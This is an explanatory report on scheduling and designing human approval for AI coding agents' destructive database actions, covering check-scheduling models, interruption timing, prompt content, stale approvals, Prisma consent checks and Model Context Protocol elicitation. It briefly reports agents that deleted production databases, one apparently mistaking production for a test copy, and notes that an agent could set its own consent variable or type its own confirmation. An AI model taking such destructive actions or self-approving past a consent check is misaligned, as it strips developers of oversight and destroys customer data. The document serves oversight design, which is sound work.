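*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats when to place checks as a scheduling problem. The researchers first watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks, including booking a hotel, turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet and playing a cooking game.

Most participants compared the final screen with what they had expected. If it looked wrong, they read through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one. They then told the agent what to do differently and waited while it redid the work from that step onwards.

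Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one of them said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step. Each check takes time even if the agent has done everything right, while a mistake that nobody notices for ten steps takes longer to find and leaves more work to redo.

### The expected time of a schedule

Suppose the person has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. Zhou and colleagues calculate the expected time to finish the task from there:

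```
T(i, j) = confirm
        + P(steps i+1 to j are all correct) × V(j)
        + the sum, for each step m from i+1 to j, of
          P(first error is at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m−1)]
```

V(j) is the shortest expected time to finish once the person knows everything up to step j is right. Diagnosis covers steps i+1 to m, because the person reads forward until they reach the error at m. The redo covers steps m to j, because that error spoils everything after it. The agent may make another mistake during the redo, so the calculation restarts from m−1, the last step the person knows is right.

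The formula is recursive, so the algorithm works backwards from the check that always follows the last step, after which the remaining time is zero. It finds the best next check for someone who has confirmed all but the last step, then all but the last two, and so on back to the start. If the agent changes its plan after an error, the algorithm runs again on the remaining steps.

A task with two steps is small enough to work by hand. Set every time to 1 and leave out correction. (Zhou and colleagues also leave it out when they look for the best schedule, because the person has to correct every error whenever the checks happen.)

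If each step is 90% accurate and the person knows that step 1 is right, checking step 2 takes one unit of work. There is a 10% chance that step 2 is wrong, which adds one unit for diagnosis, one for the redo, and then another check with the same expected work as the first. The expected work V therefore satisfies V = 1 + 0.1 × (2 + V), which gives about 1.33 units. Checking both steps this way takes twice as much, or about 2.67 units.

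If the person checks only at the end, the check takes 1 unit, and 81% of the time nothing else is needed. In 10% of cases, step 1 was wrong, which adds 1 for diagnosis and 2 for redoing both steps, and the person then starts again with the final check. In the other 9%, only step 2 was wrong, which adds 2 for diagnosis, 1 for the redo and 1.33 for checking step 2 again. The expected total E satisfies E = 1 + 0.1 × (3 + E) + 0.09 × 4.33, which gives 1.88.

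| Accuracy per step | Check only at the end | Check each step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 8 |

The single check is better for the more accurate agent, and checking each step is slightly better for the less accurate one. The two schedules are equal at about 62% accuracy. These figures assume the person keeps to the same schedule after an error. The full formula allows a switch to the better one, which lowers 2.67 to 2.59 and 8.5 to 8.25 but doesn't change which schedule is better for each agent.

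The same is true of longer tasks. Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step image-editing task and found that when accuracy was 70% or lower, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. At 99% accuracy, it had only one check, at the end. When they made a group of middle steps less reliable than the rest, the best schedule had more checks there.

### A test with simulated agents

Zhou and colleagues then compared the calculated schedule with a single final check. Their 48 participants, from a university community, supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image or played the cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. Each person did every task under both schedules, with different content but the agent's error in the same place.

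The average time to finish a task fell by 13.54%, from 264.70 seconds with the final check to 228.86 seconds with the calculated schedule. It fell by 17.44% for shopping, 15.64% for the cooking game and 7.46% for image editing. People spent more time on checks in total, but each check took 38% less time because they had only the most recent steps to consider. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the calculated schedule.

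The time saved depended heavily on where the error was. The calculated schedule was about 29% faster when the error came early and about 2% faster when it came in the middle. It was 4.5% slower when the error came late, because the person had already spent time confirming good work and a final check would have caught the error almost as soon.

The average saving in ordinary use could well be smaller than 13.54%, because every run in the comparison contained an error. At the accuracy rates that Zhou and colleagues used to set the schedules, about a third of runs would have no errors, and the extra checks would only slow those down. (Each participant also did one run without an error, so that they wouldn't always expect one.)

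The participants also had nothing to do between checks except look at a screen showing that the agent was working. Although 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow, a developer who is fixing a bug while the agent works on something else might answer differently. The experiment is good evidence about where in an agent's task to put a check, but hardly any evidence about when to interrupt someone.

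### Why this doesn't settle when to ask about a reset

Suppose the web-shop agent edits the schema, runs `prisma migrate dev`, resets the database and then applies the new migration. In the scheduling model, each check comes after a step has run. Even a developer who checked every step would see the reset only after the orders were gone, so adding more of these checks wouldn't prevent the loss.

The model also measures every loss in time and assumes that the agent can redo a bad step, but running the reset again doesn't bring back the orders. A team with a good backup could count the time needed to restore it as the redo time, but might still lose the orders placed since the last backup. Without a backup, no redo time is long enough to represent the loss. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an irreversible action early in a task can limit which corrections are possible later, so the harm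 it does includes its effect on all the steps that follow.

Finally, the model assumes that the person who checks a result always notices an error and can find where it started. But in 5 of the 40 trials in Zhou and colleagues' first study, participants failed to identify an error. In three of those trials, they could see that something was wrong but couldn't locate the first bad step. A reset would be an easy error to miss, because it leaves the right tables in place.

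These assumptions matter more as agents improve. At 99% accuracy, the best schedule for the simulated task had no checks before the end, which is sensible for editing a picture. But if an agent gets 1% of its destructive commands wrong, a final check can't reverse those mistakes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, giving the permanent deletion of a file as an example of an irreversible risk. They suggest that future work extend the redo term to include other kinds of loss, and consider mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

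### A rule for actions that nobody can undo

For an irreversible action, a simple rule is to ask if

```
q × d × L > c
```

Here q is the chance that the action is a damaging mistake, d is the chance that the person catches such a mistake, L is the loss if the mistake goes ahead, and c is the cost of asking. The rule and the numbers below are only an illustration, and nobody has measured q or L for real database commands.

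Suppose that one command in a thousand is a damaging mistake, that repairing the damage takes 100 hours of work (360,000 seconds), and that answering a prompt takes 30 seconds. Anthropic's testers refused 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts, which gives two values for the catch rate d. At 17%, asking saves an expected 61 seconds, about twice the time the prompt takes. At 5%, it saves 18 seconds, so the prompt isn't worth sending. The break-even catch rate is about 8%.

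Raising the catch rate from 5% to 17% by waiting for a better moment would be worth 43 seconds. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the delay does less harm than losing 43 seconds would. The wait itself can be longer than that, because even an hour's delay may do almost no harm if nobody needs the delivery-note column today and the agent has other things to do.

The results depend heavily on q:

| Chance that the command is a damaging mistake | Value of asking at 17% | Value of asking at 5% | Value of waiting for the better moment |
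|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.6 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61 s | 18 s | 43 s |
| 1 in 10 | 6,120 s | 1,800 s | 4,320 s |

A command to list a folder probably belongs in the top row, where a prompt wastes time whenever it appears. A forced reset by an agent that holds production credentials may be closer to the bottom row. In that row, even a careless reviewer is worth asking, and asking at a better moment is worth a 72-minute delay.

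The rule doesn't account for the effect of each prompt on later ones. If 50 prompts do lower the catch rate from 17% to 5%, and the decline is steady, each prompt lowers it by about a quarter of a percentage point. In the middle row, that drop loses nearly a second on every later request of the same kind. With 40 such requests to come, the total time lost by asking rises from 30 seconds to about 65, and the prompt is no longer worth sending even at a 17% catch rate.

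The two catch rates are also only proxies, because they come from different points in a session. Nobody has measured how many dangerous commands people refuse at a break in their work compared with the middle of it.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) applies a similar rule to robots. A robot that has failed at a task can either try a repair based on its own diagnosis or ask a person first. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If the robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the expected loss is 7.0 from acting and 5.4 from asking, so it should ask. If its diagnosis is right 80% of the time, the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. Raising the penalty for asking lowers the accuracy at which the robot should stop asking, and if the penalty is high enough, it should never ask.

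Applying that last result to a database would be dangerous if the designers set the loss too low. In the robot example, the loss from a wrong repair is fixed and fairly modest. A company that could go out of business if it lost its orders table shouldn't treat that loss as 100 hours of work, and may prefer to require a prompt before every command that could delete the table, without estimating anything.

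### Plan, step or final confirmation?

Each of the three suits a different kind of mistake. Plan approval is best at catching misunderstandings about what the person wants. Zhou and colleagues point out that early errors often come from poorly communicated goals, and early checks saved the most time on these errors. They suggest that agents present a plan for review before starting.

Misunderstandings are also the most common reason developers give for stepping in. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked for. Only 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Fifty-seven percent wanted the agent to pause when its instructions were ambiguous.

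A plan can't cover what the agent discovers later, such as the web shop's schema drift. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% of developers who had stepped in because an agent did more than they asked wanted a check-in when an agent departed from its plan, compared with 34% of the others. Such a check-in would catch the reset, which wasn't in the plan, even if the tool didn't recognise the command as destructive. But it fails if the plan contains a vague step such as "fix any migration problems".

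The destructive step therefore needs its own prompt, immediately before it runs. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system that works this way, in which developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the person before any "always" action and runs "never" actions without asking. For "maybe" actions, a model decides whether to ask. Many actions in a task can then run without a prompt, so the person can give more attention to the few prompts that remain.

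One confirmation at the end is enough for work that is easy to redo, such as writing the migration and running it on a test copy. If an agent is right 90% of the time and each mistake takes a minute to repair, stopping after every step wastes more time than it saves.

If the agent asks just before running the command, the person may have turned to other work by then. The agent can sometimes avoid this by checking for problems earlier. If it checked for drift before writing its plan, it could raise the reset while the developer was still at the terminal and had just described the task. The developer could then refuse the reset and tell the agent to use a test copy. If the agent proposes the reset again later, the tool should still hold it until a person confirms, since the database may have changed in the meantime.

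There may also be a middle period when the person has stopped watching closely but hasn't started anything else. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a study of short waits for agents, suggests that these waits may not fit the usual picture of interruption, in which someone leaves one task for another and later resumes it. A tool the researchers built for such waits reduced the time people spent away from the agent's tab. If an agent expects to reach a risky command within a minute or so, keeping the developer nearby may be better than calling them back after they've started on the rounding bug.

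### Waiting for a break in the person's work

When the developer has already moved on, the agent has to decide how to interrupt them. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, distinguishes four approaches:

- **Immediate:** the message appears at once and the person has to deal with it.
- **Negotiated:** the system announces that it has a message, and the person chooses when to open it.
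- **Mediated:** software estimates how interruptible the person is and chooses the moment for them.
- **Scheduled:** messages arrive at set times, such as once an hour.

For the reset, an immediate prompt would cover the developer's screen while they were working on the rounding bug. A negotiated prompt would show a small marker that they could open after writing down where they had got to. The negotiated prompt seems the best default for a destructive command, because the developer knows better than any software when they can be interrupted. But they may overlook the marker, as the developers interviewed by Long and colleagues sometimes did.

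Scheduled prompts are predictable, but urgent requests must wait until the next slot. They also deliver several requests together, which could encourage habituation. *Calm Agent* (2026) says that for people who run several agents, grouping requests reduces interruptions but may delay urgent decisions. It recommends basing the timing and prominence of a request on both the consequences of delay and what the person is doing.

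A mediated prompt needs a rule for when to stop waiting. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz and his colleagues proposed one called bounded deferral, which *Intelligent Notification Systems* describes. If the person is busy, the system holds the message until they are free or a maximum wait they set in advance runs out.

A time limit must control only when the agent asks to run a destructive command, never when it runs the command. If the developer sets a limit of 30 minutes, the agent should ask for confirmation of the reset within 30 minutes, then wait for an answer before running it.

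The best moment to deliver a held message is usually a breakpoint, a moment between two pieces of work when an interruption is least disruptive. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) tested interruptions at different moments in a task, and the survey *Intelligent Notification Systems* cites a controlled experiment showing that breakpoints within a task are good moments to interrupt. Later work by the same group, including Iqbal, aimed to detect breakpoints automatically and hold notifications until one arrived. The survey also reports that people find an interruption less disruptive at the beginning of a task than in its later phases.

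These studies mostly measure how much an interruption disturbs the task it interrupts, but protecting a database depends on how well the person judges the request. The warning experiments by Jenkins and colleagues connect the two, since people made far fewer mistakes when a warning came just after a memory task than during it. Asking at a breakpoint probably helps in the same way, because the developer has less to keep in mind. But better timing doesn't give developers facts they never had, such as which database the reset would empty.

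### What studies of coding assistants add

A code editor can directly detect some breakpoints in a developer's work. Developers usually commit a finished piece of work to version control, which saves a named set of code changes and is unrelated to the database's COMMIT. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this moment in a five-day study of 15 professional developers doing their normal work. An assistant in the editor offered code quality suggestions at three moments.

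| When the assistant offered help | Offers | Developer opened the suggestion | Developer dismissed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a commit | 155 | 52% | not given |
| After an ambiguous request to the AI | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer declined an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

The commit was the most successful of the three, and the share of offers that developers opened stayed stable over the five days. One participant said that after a commit they were still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code. The commit's success fits the breakpoint theory, and unlike most of the older experiments, this study observed developers working on their own projects.

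But the assistant offered different things at different moments, so the study can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the offer. After a commit, it offered to review the finished code. After a developer declined an edit, it offered more of the help they had just turned down, which might have annoyed them at any time. Developers who open a suggestion also may not judge it well, and nobody in the study had to decide whether to run a dangerous command.

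Kuo and colleagues also found that developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to respond to a code suggestion when the assistant had started the chat, compared with 101.4 seconds when they had started it themselves. The researchers interpret the shorter time as a sign that the suggestions fitted what the developers were thinking about. That may be right for code, but when an agent asks to reset a database, a faster answer could just as easily mean that the person checked less.

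Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, found that an AI assistant can disrupt programmers even when it steps in at a good moment. Their 18 participants programmed with three versions of an assistant. The version that stepped in at task boundaries reduced the time people needed to understand its responses, compared with one that only responded to requests, but it also disrupted their work and left them less aware of what it was doing. Adding a visible cursor for the assistant, and conversations attached to particular places in the code, significantly reduced the disruption. An agent's question about a database change might therefore be less disruptive if the developer can already see roughly what the agent has been doing.

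Bad timing can also stop people from reading requests. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) cites research in which developers often dismissed suggestions unread when tools made them too eagerly. Those developers missed a bit of help, but dismissing a request to reset production unread would be a safe mistake, provided that the dismissal counts as a refusal.

### What the agent does while it waits

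A delay matters less if the agent has other work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share access to one person, who is available only some of the time. Each agent lacks a piece of information and can search for it, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

Wang and colleagues' model shows that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking sooner, because the person may answer while the work continues. In one of their examples, an agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails, but if it has one unit of work left, it should ask at once. The chance that it ends up needing a human answer then rises from 50% to 75%. Rating an agent by how rarely it asks would therefore penalise sensible behaviour.

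In the web shop example, the agent should therefore send its question as soon as it finds the drift, then write the migration and try it on a test copy while the question waits for a breakpoint. Wang and colleagues also let agents withdraw a question if they find the answer themselves. If the agent finds a way to add the column without a reset while the question is waiting, it can withdraw the request, and the developer never has to judge it.

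The agent should stop to ask at a safe point. An open transaction may hold up other work, and a half-finished migration may leave the service broken. If an answer could take a while, it is better to ask before starting the transaction or migration.

When several agents are waiting, there may be no fixed order in which the person should answer them. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a person with two tasks waiting should answer the more urgent one first. If a third task is added that only the person can resolve, the person should instead start with the less urgent of the original two, because the agent on the urgent task has a good chance of finding its own answer in the meantime. The model assumes that human answers are always correct, so it can't show how the order affects the quality of approvals. It also concerns missing information rather than permission, such as approval to delete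 a table, which an agent can't get by searching.

### Urgent repairs

Some requests are too urgent to hold until the developer's next commit. Suppose the web shop is down because its disk is full, and the agent asks to delete a table of old logs. Customers can't order anything until someone frees some space, so the developer should see the request right away.

Bounded deferral solves this if the maximum delay depends on urgency. For the delivery-note column, it could be several hours. For an outage, it should be close to zero, and the request should be noticeable enough to get a busy person's attention. The person who answers will often be working on the outage already, so the prompt will be part of their main task and interrupt them very little.

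But urgency doesn't make the command safer. A developer who is losing sales every minute has a strong reason to approve anything that might help, and the agent may have picked the wrong table. If the command has a one-in-ten chance of being a damaging mistake, asking at a better moment is worth 4,320 seconds of work in the illustration above. Even if each second of the outage does as much harm as ten lost seconds of work, a pause of about seven minutes would be justified, as long as it raises the catch rate from 5% to 17%. During the pause, the developer could look at the table, or the agent could try something reversible, such as adding disk space, which might end the outage without deleting anything.

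## What should the request show, and what should an approval permit?

A request to change a production database should show which database the command will reach, what it will delete and whether a backup can restore the data. The database and the software around it should supply these facts, because an agent that is mistaken about its target will also describe it wrongly. An approval should permit one command on one database, only while the database is still in the state the person was shown, and should expire soon. Some current tools do part of this, but their documentation gives no figures for the mistakes these features prevent.

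### Rewriting "Allow this command?"

In the web shop, the agent wants to clear the schema drift with a reset before it adds the delivery-note column. A poor prompt would look like this:

```
Allow this command?
prisma migrate reset --force

[Yes]  [No]
```

Even a developer with nothing else on their mind couldn't answer this well, because the command doesn't name a database. A better prompt might be:

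```
This will DELETE ALL DATA in a PRODUCTION database.

If an agent wants to run `prisma migrate reset --force` on `shop_prod` at `db.shop.example`, the request should show that the command will delete all 23 tables, including 12,480 orders, the latest from 2 minutes ago. It should also show that the database was backed up at 02:00 today and the backup is stored separately, but that restoring it has never been tested. It should include an alternative that deletes nothing, which is to write the migration on a test copy and then apply it with `prisma migrate deploy`. The agent's reason, "The schema has drifted, so I can't apply the migration," should be marked as not checked.

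[Refuse and try the alternative]  [Refuse]  [Approve once]
```

The figures are invented, but a tool could look up each of them. The developer no longer has to remember what a reset does or recognise an address. If the "production" label is missing, the time of the latest order still suggests that the database is live, since test copies rarely get a new order every few minutes. The first button makes refusing about as easy as approving, because a busy developer doesn't have to work out what the agent should do instead.

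Prisma 7's reset prompt names the database and its address. In an example from Mintlify's *prisma migrate*, a third-party copy of the documentation, the prompt ends with "(y/N)", where the capital N conventionally means that pressing Enter alone counts as a no. But `--force` skips the prompt, so a developer who approves an agent's command with that flag may see less than one who runs the reset themselves without it.

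A more informative request doesn't guarantee a better decision. Bila read that all data would be lost and went ahead anyway. Elbitar and colleagues found that giving a reason made people more likely to grant app permissions, but didn't test whether it helped them refuse harmful ones. The agent's reason should therefore go at the bottom of the request, marked as unchecked. A request this long makes sense only for destructive actions, because developers would soon stop reading if every file edit came with ten lines of detail.

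### Facts the agent shouldn't supply

| Fact | Where it should come from |
|---|---|
| Database name and address | The connection that the command will use |
| Production or test | A list the team keeps where the agent can't edit it |
| Exact command | The program that will run it |
| Rows and tables affected | A count or dry run on the same database |
| Backup | The backup system's records, and the date of the last test restore |
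| Reason and alternative | The agent, labelled as its own words |

A tool can query the server for the database's name, but the name may not help much in identifying it, because hosting companies often give every customer's database the same default name. Databases also have no built-in record of whether customers depend on them. The team has to record whether each address is production, and the tool should treat any unrecorded address as production.

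Some commands, like the one that wiped production at Wisp, take more than one database address, so the prompt should list every database the command can write to.

A dry run reports what a command would do without keeping the changes. For a DELETE, the tool can count the rows that match the same WHERE clause, or run the statement in a transaction and roll it back. A count of matching rows can be too low, because the database may automatically delete dependent rows in other tables, such as the items in each order. PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN normally estimates what a statement will do without running it, but EXPLAIN ANALYZE runs the statement, so an agent that uses it to preview a DELETE will delete the rows.

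The backup line has to describe a backup that will survive the action. At PocketOS, "Backup: yes" would have been accurate when the agent asked, but the backups were on the volume it deleted and would have been gone nine seconds later. A backup that nobody has ever restored may not work, so the prompt also gives the date of the last restore test.

Software can also report facts wrongly. According to Prisma's *db migrate*, versions before 8.0.0-rc.20 sometimes reported that a failed change to a MongoDB database had altered nothing when some operations had stayed applied. A developer can fix a bug like that once for everyone, but an agent can make a new mistake in each description it writes.

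Prisma's explicit-consent check, which blocks an agent's forced reset until the user agrees, relies on the agent to tell the user most of these facts. According to Prisma's *reset* for version 7, the agent is supposed to warn the user that the action irreversibly destroys all data and confirm whether the database is for development or production. If the user agrees, the agent itself records the consent in an environment variable, a named setting that Prisma reads when the agent reruns the command.

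This improves on a silent reset because it gives the developer a chance to object. But an agent that mistook production for a test copy, as the one at PocketOS apparently did, could follow Prisma's instructions and still tell the developer that the database was for development. Burk (2025) claims in the launch announcement, *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*, that the feature ensures that AI tools don't run such operations automatically. That claim is too strong, because Prisma can detect the variable but can't verify that a person agreed before the agent set it.

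Salesforce's *SafetyAndGuardrails*, a sample design for agents that delete business records, has the same weakness, since the agent decides that the user has confirmed and saves this as a true-or-false value. However, the software does use the database to count the records that depend on the one to be deleted, and the agent can't use the delete action unless the count is zero. The count comes after the confirmation. In one sample conversation, the user confirms a deletion and only then learns that three other records depend on it. If the software counted first, the request could include the number of dependent records, which could help the user decide.

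### Typing, waiting and asking a colleague

A good prompt helps little if the person approves it without reading it. Designers can make approval harder, but each method addresses a different mistake and loses effectiveness in a different way.

A typed confirmation that asks only for "yes" prevents little more than an accidental click. One that asks for the database's name could catch a mistaken target, but if the prompt displays the name, a developer can copy `shop_prod` while still believing it is a test database. It would be better to ask "Which environment do you expect this to delete?" and refuse the command if the developer types "test" and the address belongs to production. That would catch the wrong belief even if the developer hadn't read the rest of the prompt.

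The evidence from other settings that typing the environment's name catches mistakes is indirect. CISA recommends number matching for sign-ins, but its recommendation doesn't show how often the method catches mistaken approvals. Typing can also become automatic. The tool would catch a developer who resets test databases all day and types "test" on production out of habit, but not one who works on production all day and types "production" out of habit.

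An agent with access to the terminal could type the confirmation itself, so the tool has to collect it somewhere the agent can't enter it. Salesforce's sample accepts "yes" or "proceed" instead of requiring an exact phrase, to be more user-friendly, and it accepts a confirmation given earlier in the conversation.

An enforced delay before approval, such as a button that stays inactive for five seconds, is meant to prevent reflexive clicks. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' tests of dialogs that briefly blocked the risky choice make this idea plausible, though the dialogs weren't database prompts. The delay could stop helping if people learn to switch to another window while they wait, because they would return to the prompt thinking about something else.

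A delay after approval gives people time to notice a mistake and cancel the action. Railway waits 48 hours before it permanently deletes a volume, which helps even if nobody approved the deletion. But the delay only helps if somebody notices in time. People will notice within minutes if a deletion takes the web shop offline, but they probably won't notice in time if it removes invoices that the shop needs once a year. Teams that want to free up space may also get used to looking for ways around the wait.

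A second approver can correct a belief that the first person holds confidently, such as which of two addresses is production. The colleague also isn't waiting for the delivery-note column, so they have less reason to hurry. If each person catches 17% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, and their mistakes are independent, together they catch:

```
1 − (1 − 0.17)² = 31%
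```

At the later rate of 5%, two people catch about 10%. The true figures could be lower, because reviewers who read the same misleading prompt will tend to make the same mistake. In Anthropic's study, even people and the permission classifier missed some of the same kinds of problems. Each approver may also check less carefully because they expect the other to do it. The second approver should see the facts directly, without the first person's answer, and shouldn't have to rely on a chat message asking them to click yes.

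When nobody answers a request, the safe default is to refuse it. This default works without anyone's attention, and a team can test it by leaving a harmless request unanswered. But if unanswered requests keep ending long jobs, somebody may lose patience and change the default to approval or add a rule that skips the prompt. Saving the agent's work when a request times out makes this much less tempting.

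### A request sent at 10:00 and answered at 14:00

A stale approval can go wrong even when the person reads everything and thinks it over. Suppose the web shop's developer asks the agent to clear out old test orders, which all have the status "draft".

1. At 10:00, the agent finds 214 draft orders, all from the shop's test account. It asks to run `DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'draft';` and the prompt correctly shows that this would delete 214 rows.
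2. The developer is in meetings. Just after 10:00, a colleague releases a feature that saves customers' unfinished orders, and it gives them the status "draft" too.
3. By 14:00, customers have saved 37 drafts. The developer reads the request carefully and approves the deletion of 214 test orders.
4. The command deletes 251 orders, 37 of which belong to customers.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure, meaning something changed between the check and the action that relied on it. Chen and colleagues point out that even a short delay can cause one when an agent is clicking through a screen, and here the delay was four hours.

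Setting an expiry time on the approval helps, but not enough. Customers save about nine drafts an hour, so a ten-minute limit reduces the expected number of customer orders at risk from 37 to about 1.5. But if drafts arrive independently at a steady rate, there is still a 79% chance that at least one arrives within those ten minutes.

The tool should also tie the approval to the statement, the target and the state of the data. Tying it to the statement stops the agent from getting approval for one command and running another, though that wouldn't have helped here because the statement never changed. Tying it to the target means recording the server's address as well as the command, because `prisma migrate reset --force` reads the same after someone edits the settings file to point to a different database.

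For the draft orders, the easiest way to tie the approval to the state is to approve a list of rows, not a rule for finding them. The tool saves the IDs of the 214 orders and runs:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders
WHERE id IN (/* the 214 approved IDs */)
  AND status = 'draft'
RETURNING id;
-- If all 214 IDs come back: COMMIT;
-- If not: ROLLBACK; and ask again
```

The 37 customer orders aren't on the list, so the command can't delete them. If someone has turned one of the 214 into a real order since 10:00, its status has changed, so the command skips it and returns fewer IDs. The check comes after the DELETE but before the COMMIT because the data could change between a separate, earlier count and the DELETE. Comparing totals isn't enough, since two customer orders could replace two test orders without changing the total.

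A reset deletes everything, so there is no list to approve. The tool can compare the schema, the row counts and the time of the latest order with what the developer saw, but in a busy shop some of these will always have changed. A team that must reset a live database should stop new orders and take a fresh backup before asking for approval.

A tool can hold a request until the developer reaches a breakpoint and still let approvals expire quickly, if it gathers the facts when the developer opens the request. At 14:00, the developer would see that the command will delete 251 orders, including 37 created since the agent first asked. An approval based on those facts would need to last only a minute or two.

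### Expiring answers in the Model Context Protocol

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol includes several of these protections. A server is a program that offers tools, such as one that runs database queries, and a client is the program that connects an agent to those tools and shows prompts to the user. A server can send the user a question during a tool call, which the protocol calls elicitation. The database tool can therefore write the question itself and include a row count it has just made, without relying on the agent's description.

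Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires clients to show which server is asking and to offer clear ways to decline or cancel. The server receives "accept", "decline" or "cancel", which means the user closed the question without choosing, so a dismissed dialog is not treated as consent. However, the page suggests that a server might ask again later after a cancellation. The protocol's Python library lets a server ask up to ten times in one call by default, and a developer who gets ten requests for the same deletion may say yes just to stop them. A database tool should set a much lower limit.

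The protocol also lets servers supply default answers, and Model Context Protocol recommends that clients that support defaults pre-fill the form with them. This is useful for a postal address, but if a server sets the default answer to "Delete all orders?" to "true", a user could approve the deletion by carelessly clicking "Submit".

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* describes what happens to the tool call in the meantime:

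1. The client sends the call, for example to delete the draft orders.
2. The server ends that call without a result, and returns a question and usually a token, a piece of text that the client must send back unchanged.
3. The client shows the question to the user.
4. If the user answers, the client sends the original call again with the answer and the token.
5. The server checks both and runs the command.

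If nobody answers, the client has nothing to send back, so a properly written server never runs the command. The specification recommends that the token be valid only for the same user, the same request and a short time. The Python library's default is 600 seconds, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*. With that default, if the developer answered a 10:00 question at 14:00, the answer would fail and the client would have to start again.

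For questions made with its standard method, the library checks whether the wording has changed, but not whether the underlying data has. If the question includes "214 orders" and the count has since risen to 215, the server asks again. This is useful for the draft orders. At about nine new drafts an hour, the count has a 14% chance of changing while the developer takes a minute to answer. In a shop with a new draft every second, the question would change every time until the call reached its ten-round limit and failed. The guide therefore warns against putting constantly changing data in a question, so a busy shop would do better to approve a fixed list of orders.

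The token doesn't prevent reuse by itself either. If a client sent the same approved DELETE twice within ten minutes, the second request could remove drafts that arrived after the first. The specification leaves it to the server to make sure an approval works only once.

None of this proves that a person answered. The sample client in the Python guide automatically answers "accept" to every question, as a placeholder for a real screen. If a team left that code in place, the database tool would receive an "accept" that looked the same as a considered approval.

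Servers can also label a tool as destructive, and the protocol treats unlabelled tools as potentially destructive. But Model Context Protocol (2026) reported in March that no client showed these labels in its approval prompts, and stressed that they don't enforce anything. Each label also applies to a whole tool, so a general "run SQL" tool has the same label whether the agent is about to read one row or delete a table. The person approving the request therefore still needs to see the actual statement.

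### "Once" and "always allow"

"Approve once" should permit only the command shown in the prompt. "Always allow" creates a rule that also approves future requests, often by matching the text of the command. A developer who chooses it for `prisma migrate reset` while working on a test copy may also have allowed the same command to run on production later.

A standing permission is safer if it has a specific target and an end date. For example, Sundarani's suggested rules for agents require a person to confirm any reset, except on a temporary database that the agent created for its current task, which is automatically deleted after 72 hours unless someone claims it. Prisma's consent check doesn't make this exception, so it interrupts those harmless resets too, and developers get more used to approving requests.

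If the agent sets the consent variable for a whole terminal session instead of a single command, the variable could become an accidental "always allow", and a later reset might go through on the same consent. Prisma's documentation doesn't mention the consent expiring or being tied to a named database.

Prisma 8, released in July 2026, narrows what an approval covers. Madden compares the older override flags to blank cheques, since `--accept-data-loss` accepted any data loss the command caused. Prisma 8 has no reset command. Its `db update` command, meant for development databases, stops before destroying data and lists the destructive operations. Rerunning it with `-y` approves only the operations in the current plan. This is much better, but if the database changes before the agent reruns the command, the plan may differ from the one the developer read.

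A newer option avoids most of that problem by having the user name what they are willing to lose. Prisma's *db update* describes a `--delete` flag for the data of a particular table, field or other item. If the developer approves deleting an old "gift message" field, that approval doesn't cover the orders table, even if the new plan would delete it. The flag doesn't limit the number of rows, so the developer could still lose gift messages that customers wrote after the approval.

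### Trying the change on a copy first

A database branch is a copy that an agent can change without affecting production. Applying the finished change to production is a separate step that a person approves. Replit currently uses a similar design, in which the user publishes changes from a development copy.

Sundarani recommends a simple version in which the agent creates a temporary database, applies every migration including the new one, runs the project's tests and proposes the change only if everything succeeds. This catches migrations that don't work at all, but the temporary database has no customer data. If the agent makes the delivery note compulsory for every order, the migration will succeed on an empty table and fail on production, where thousands of existing orders have no note. So the person still has to read the migration with the real data in mind.

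A copy that includes production's data would catch that failure. Madden describes a planned service for Prisma's own hosted databases that would duplicate production, try the migration on the duplicate and report the result. It could also apply the migration to production, taking a backup immediately beforehand. The agent would never need the production password. The service was still "coming soon" in July 2026, so it doesn't yet provide evidence that this approach works.

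Prisma 8 already separates planning a migration from applying it. According to Prisma's *How migrations work*, the developer changes a description of the tables the application needs, plans a migration, reviews it and then applies it. Madden adds that the plan labels each operation that destroys data as "destructive". Each database also records its current schema version, and a migration runs only if it starts from that exact version. In the web shop, this check should stop a migration written for a different version before it changes anything.

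Madden claims that the marker also stops a migration when the connection string is wrong, but it can do so only if the two databases are at different versions. When a test copy and production are at the same version, as they often are, a migration meant for the test copy would pass the check on production. The marker also covers only the schema, so 37 new customer orders wouldn't change it. Madden concedes that an agent with the production password can connect directly and skip all these checks. Removing the reset command makes an accidental reset through Prisma impossible, which a prompt can't guarantee, but the article gives no figures on whether Prisma 8 users lose less data.

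## Which database actions should need a person's approval at all?

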